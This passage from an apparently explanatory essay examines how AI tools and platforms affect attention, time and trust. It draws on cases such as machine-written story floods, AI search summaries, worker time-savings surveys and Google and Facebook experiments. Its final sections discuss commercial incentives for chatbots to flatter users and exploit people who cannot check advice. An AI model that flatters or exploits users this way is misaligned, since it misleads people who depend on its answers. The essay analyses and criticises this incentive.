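The people doing the persuading are in a different position, because an election has a fixed number of votes and one party's gain from a better persuader is another's loss. If every party buys one, they enter an arms race of the kind Alexander describes, and voters spend more of their attention on campaign messages.

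Machine-written text creates a similar problem, because it takes far less time to write but just as long to read. In February 2023, the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped accepting submissions after receiving about 500 machine-written stories in under three weeks, alongside about 700 by people. If an editor needs five minutes to reject a story, the extra 500 take up about 42 hours, or roughly a working week. Human writers also lost a place to send their work until the magazine reopened.

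Online communities that rely on volunteers are vulnerable in the same way. In August 2025, Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule that lets administrators delete obviously machine-written articles without the usual week of discussion, because discussing each one would take far longer than producing it. Such a rule protects attention by reducing the number of messages that reach people, but only as long as moderators can recognise machine-written text.

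A search summary written by an AI system can pass Simon's test by saving a reader from opening five pages, since it then absorbs more than it produces. But it may also reduce visits to the sites it draws on. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of searches with such a summary and 15 per cent of those without. Some of that gap may come from the kinds of question that trigger a summary. If the summaries cause the rest, the sites that published the pages are losing visitors they need to fund new ones, and the summaries will eventually have less to summarise.

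### What people do with the time AI saves

AI also saves time. In a late 2024 survey of American workers by Bick, Blandin and Deming, those who used generative AI reported saving 5.4 per cent of their working hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. That averages 19 minutes a day over seven days, well below the 48 minutes a day of unintended social media use that Allcott and colleagues estimated. The two surveys covered different people, so only the rough sizes can be compared.

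Workers can badly misjudge how much time a tool saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The trial was small and its tools are now out of date, so it is better evidence about the reliability of self-reports than about how AI tools affect programmers' speed today.

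How people use their time matters as much as how much of it they have. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots were likely to help. Users saved about 3 per cent of their time on average. More than 80 per cent of them said they spent the saved time on other work tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent took more breaks or leisure. Their pay reflected little of the gain.

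An employer who pays for a fixed number of hours decides how they are used, so the time AI saves at work mostly serves the employer's objective. People who are self-employed, or who use AI for a personal task such as a tax form, keep the time they save. Past economic growth shortened working hours with the help of unions and laws, and the Danish figures give no reason to expect that AI will shorten them by itself.

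### When better service raises use and trust together

The exploitative firm in the first table judged its policy too early, and two companies have published evidence of the same mistake in their own measurements.

In 2015, three Google researchers, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, described experiments that varied the advertisements shown beside search results. People who saw many poor advertisements learned to ignore even good ones, while people who saw fewer and better ones became more willing to look at them. Short tests did not show this, because more advertisements earned more in the first weeks. Google then halved the number of search advertisements on mobile phones, expecting that users would become more willing to click and that this would make up for the lost income over time.

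Facebook had a similar experience with notifications. In 2022 its analysts reported that sending people only a few of the most useful ones reduced visits at first. After about a year, these people were more satisfied and visited more often than people who were sent more notifications.

In both cases use and trust rose together because users could tell good service from bad. People notice a useless notification within seconds, but a flattering answer to a question about their marriage might never look like bad advice to them. So these results support honest design where people can soon judge quality, but they give no reason to expect that a company's long-run interest will stop it from flattering users. Both companies also chose which results to publish.

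### For whom the tradeoff is forced

Time is the only one of the three where the tradeoff is strictly forced, and many people lose little by it. Somebody who scrolls while waiting for a bus gives up almost nothing. But the 13 per cent whose self-control problems add more than 100 minutes a day lose nearly 12 hours a week that they had meant to spend otherwise. Their families may also lose their company, although neither experiment surveyed the families. Children could lose more, because they have less say over their phones and more to learn from other uses of the time, but the addiction experiment didn't include anyone under 18.

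Whether saving people's attention forces the loss of something else they value depends on who controls the filter. Milli and colleagues found that a feed could be improved without removing anything users wanted, and an assistant that works for its reader can make further improvements. But editors, moderators, teachers and others who must read what strangers send them can't avoid the tradeoff, because any filter might reject an honest submission.

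Honest service can build trust for everybody at once, so nothing forces a loss of trust, and a platform that loses it does so by its own choices. An optimiser that exploits people loses less the longer they take to find out, so the people most at risk are those who can't check the advice they get, including those who come to a chatbot because they have nobody else to ask.

These incentives depend partly on how a service earns money. A platform that sells advertisements gains from each extra minute of use. A subscription service earns the same whether a user spends 20 minutes a day on it or 60, so its owner has no direct reason to seek more of the user's time. But a subscriber who enjoys being told that he is right is more likely to renew. Charging a fee therefore weakens the competition for time but not the incentive to flatter. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require developers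 to measure flattery before they release a model, which would make the omitted value visible without waiting for users to notice the loss.
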